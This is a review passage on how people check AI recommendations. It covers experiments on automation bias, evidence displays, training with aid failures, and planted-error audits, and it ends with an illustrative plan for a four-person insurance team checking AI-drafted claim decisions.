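Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested giving people background information before the AI's advice. Ninety people decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Some first saw the weather, the positions of satellites and the probe's angle of entry. They agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations less often than people without this information, though still in roughly 40% of cases at best.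 They also reported more effort and mental demand. But the AI failed only in certain weather, which the other participants couldn't see, so the benefit may have come from having the relevant evidence at all rather than from getting it before the advice.

A question that makes people stop and think takes less time than a full answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for office writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before judging each draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. The group that only identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but only its difference from the "what if" group was statistically significant. The questions did not noticeably increase the load people reported.

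The evidence for the assumptions question is weaker than this suggests. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who got this question had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly compared with people who got no questions. Because the two analyses give opposite results, there is little reason yet to add such questions to a busy team's work. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the group that got them accepted the most faulty drafts, so staff opinion is a poor guide to which questions work.

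### Faster checks that catch fewer errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support for checking. They asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about science articles, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three passages a search program rated most relevant, and the third got an AI model's explanation of the answer. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from each group's accuracy and how often it accepted answers.

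| Measure | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the number of errors people caught differed widely. At these speeds, a person with AI explanations could judge about 142 answers in an hour and catch 17 errors. Someone with the full article would judge only 79 but also catch 17, and someone with the passages would judge 109 and catch 26.

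The passages would be less attractive with a more accurate AI. If 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would reject nearly four right answers for every error they caught. Short passages can also leave out something important. When the answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. A sensible display might therefore show the passages first and link to the full source.

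The experiment may exaggerate the harm from AI explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but had asked that AI to justify the answer. An AI that looked for problems might help people catch more errors.

### Meeting failures in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some trainees experienced missed alarms, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more than the others did and made as many commission errors. In a similar experiment, also with 24 people, trainees who experienced rare failures did check the aid's diagnoses more afterwards, though not always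 enough. Training should therefore include every kind of failure that people need to catch, both missing alerts and plausible wrong advice.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing an aid's failures had stronger effects than seeing it work. A few failures in training may therefore be enough, and too many could make people distrust a good system.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's errors, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate complacency. This is consistent with the experiments, in which experiencing failures reduced these problems without eliminating them. Alami's training also reduced blind reliance, but training doesn't give busy people more time to check advice.

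### Testing whether people still check

A manager can estimate how many errors checkers miss by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they catch. Suppose checkers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and also find 24 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 24 / 0.8 = 30 of them, and about six got through. The manager needs to plant a fair number of errors, because if checkers caught 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%. The software must also remove every planted error before the work leaves the team.

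Lijo tested an AI reviewer by planting errors, and it caught all of them whenever it looked up every figure. This shows that planted errors can measure checking, but not that they make people more careful. They might, because they make errors more common, and *Flow-by-Flow* points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If so, people would probably catch a smaller share of errors once the planting stopped, and the test would overstate how well they normally check.

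Logging which evidence people open takes less work than planting errors. The log is best for finding skipped checks, because someone who approves a payment without opening the invoice can't have compared the two. But people can open the evidence and still miss the error, as some did in the capsule experiment. If managers reward staff for opening documents, some will also open them without reading. Planted errors are therefore better for finding checks that were done badly.

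Neither method shows whether the team would do better without the AI. To find out, the team has to do some of its work unaided, with the usual phone calls and deadlines. Reliably detecting a difference between 80% accuracy unaided and 90% with the AI takes about 200 items in each condition, and detecting a difference between 80% and 85% takes about 900. A small team can therefore detect only large effects.

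### An illustrative plan for four people

This plan uses invented numbers to show how the measures could fit together. An insurer's AI system drafts 60 claim decisions an hour, and three of them (5%) are wrong. Four people check the drafts and answer the phone. A check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors, and correcting an error takes ten minutes.

Two people answer the phone while the other two check, and they swap every hour. The checkers have 120 minutes between them but plan to use only 90, so that a run of difficult claims doesn't cause a long queue. This is enough for 24 checks (72 minutes) and about 18 minutes of corrections. Next to each draft, the software shows the relevant passages from the policy and a link to the full document, but no AI verdict on whether the draft is right.

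| Type of claim | Claims per hour | Wrong drafts per hour | Checks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large payout | 6 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Low AI confidence | 12 | 1.8 | 12 |
| All others | 42 | 0.9 | 5, chosen at random |
| Planted error | 1 | – | 1 |

The checkers correct about 1.8 of the three wrong drafts, so about 1.2 wrong decisions an hour reach customers. If they chose all their claims at random, about 2.1 would. Checking every claim would reduce the number to 0.6, but would take four or five checkers instead of two. Preventing each additional error would take about four hours of work, and the insurer has to decide whether that is worthwhile.

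When claims arrive faster than planned, large payouts wait until someone has checked them. The checkers skip some of the claims the AI had low confidence in, starting with the smallest payouts. They keep doing the random checks, because that is how the team would notice if the AI got worse at claims it was confident about.

One day a week, each checker decides one claim an hour without seeing the AI's draft. At eight minutes each, these claims take about as long as the five random checks, which the team skips that day. That leaves 140 random checks in a 35-hour week, which should find two or three errors. Finding eight would almost certainly mean the AI had become less accurate on the randomly checked claims. There are about 150 planted errors a month, enough to estimate the share that checkers catch to within six or seven percentage points.

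After 14 weeks, the team has about 200 unaided decisions. A senior colleague who doesn't know which decisions involved AI then judges them alongside 200 assisted ones on similar claims. If the unaided decisions are clearly better, the insurer will know how much accuracy it loses by using AI to work faster. Deciding all 60 claims an hour without AI would take at least eight people.
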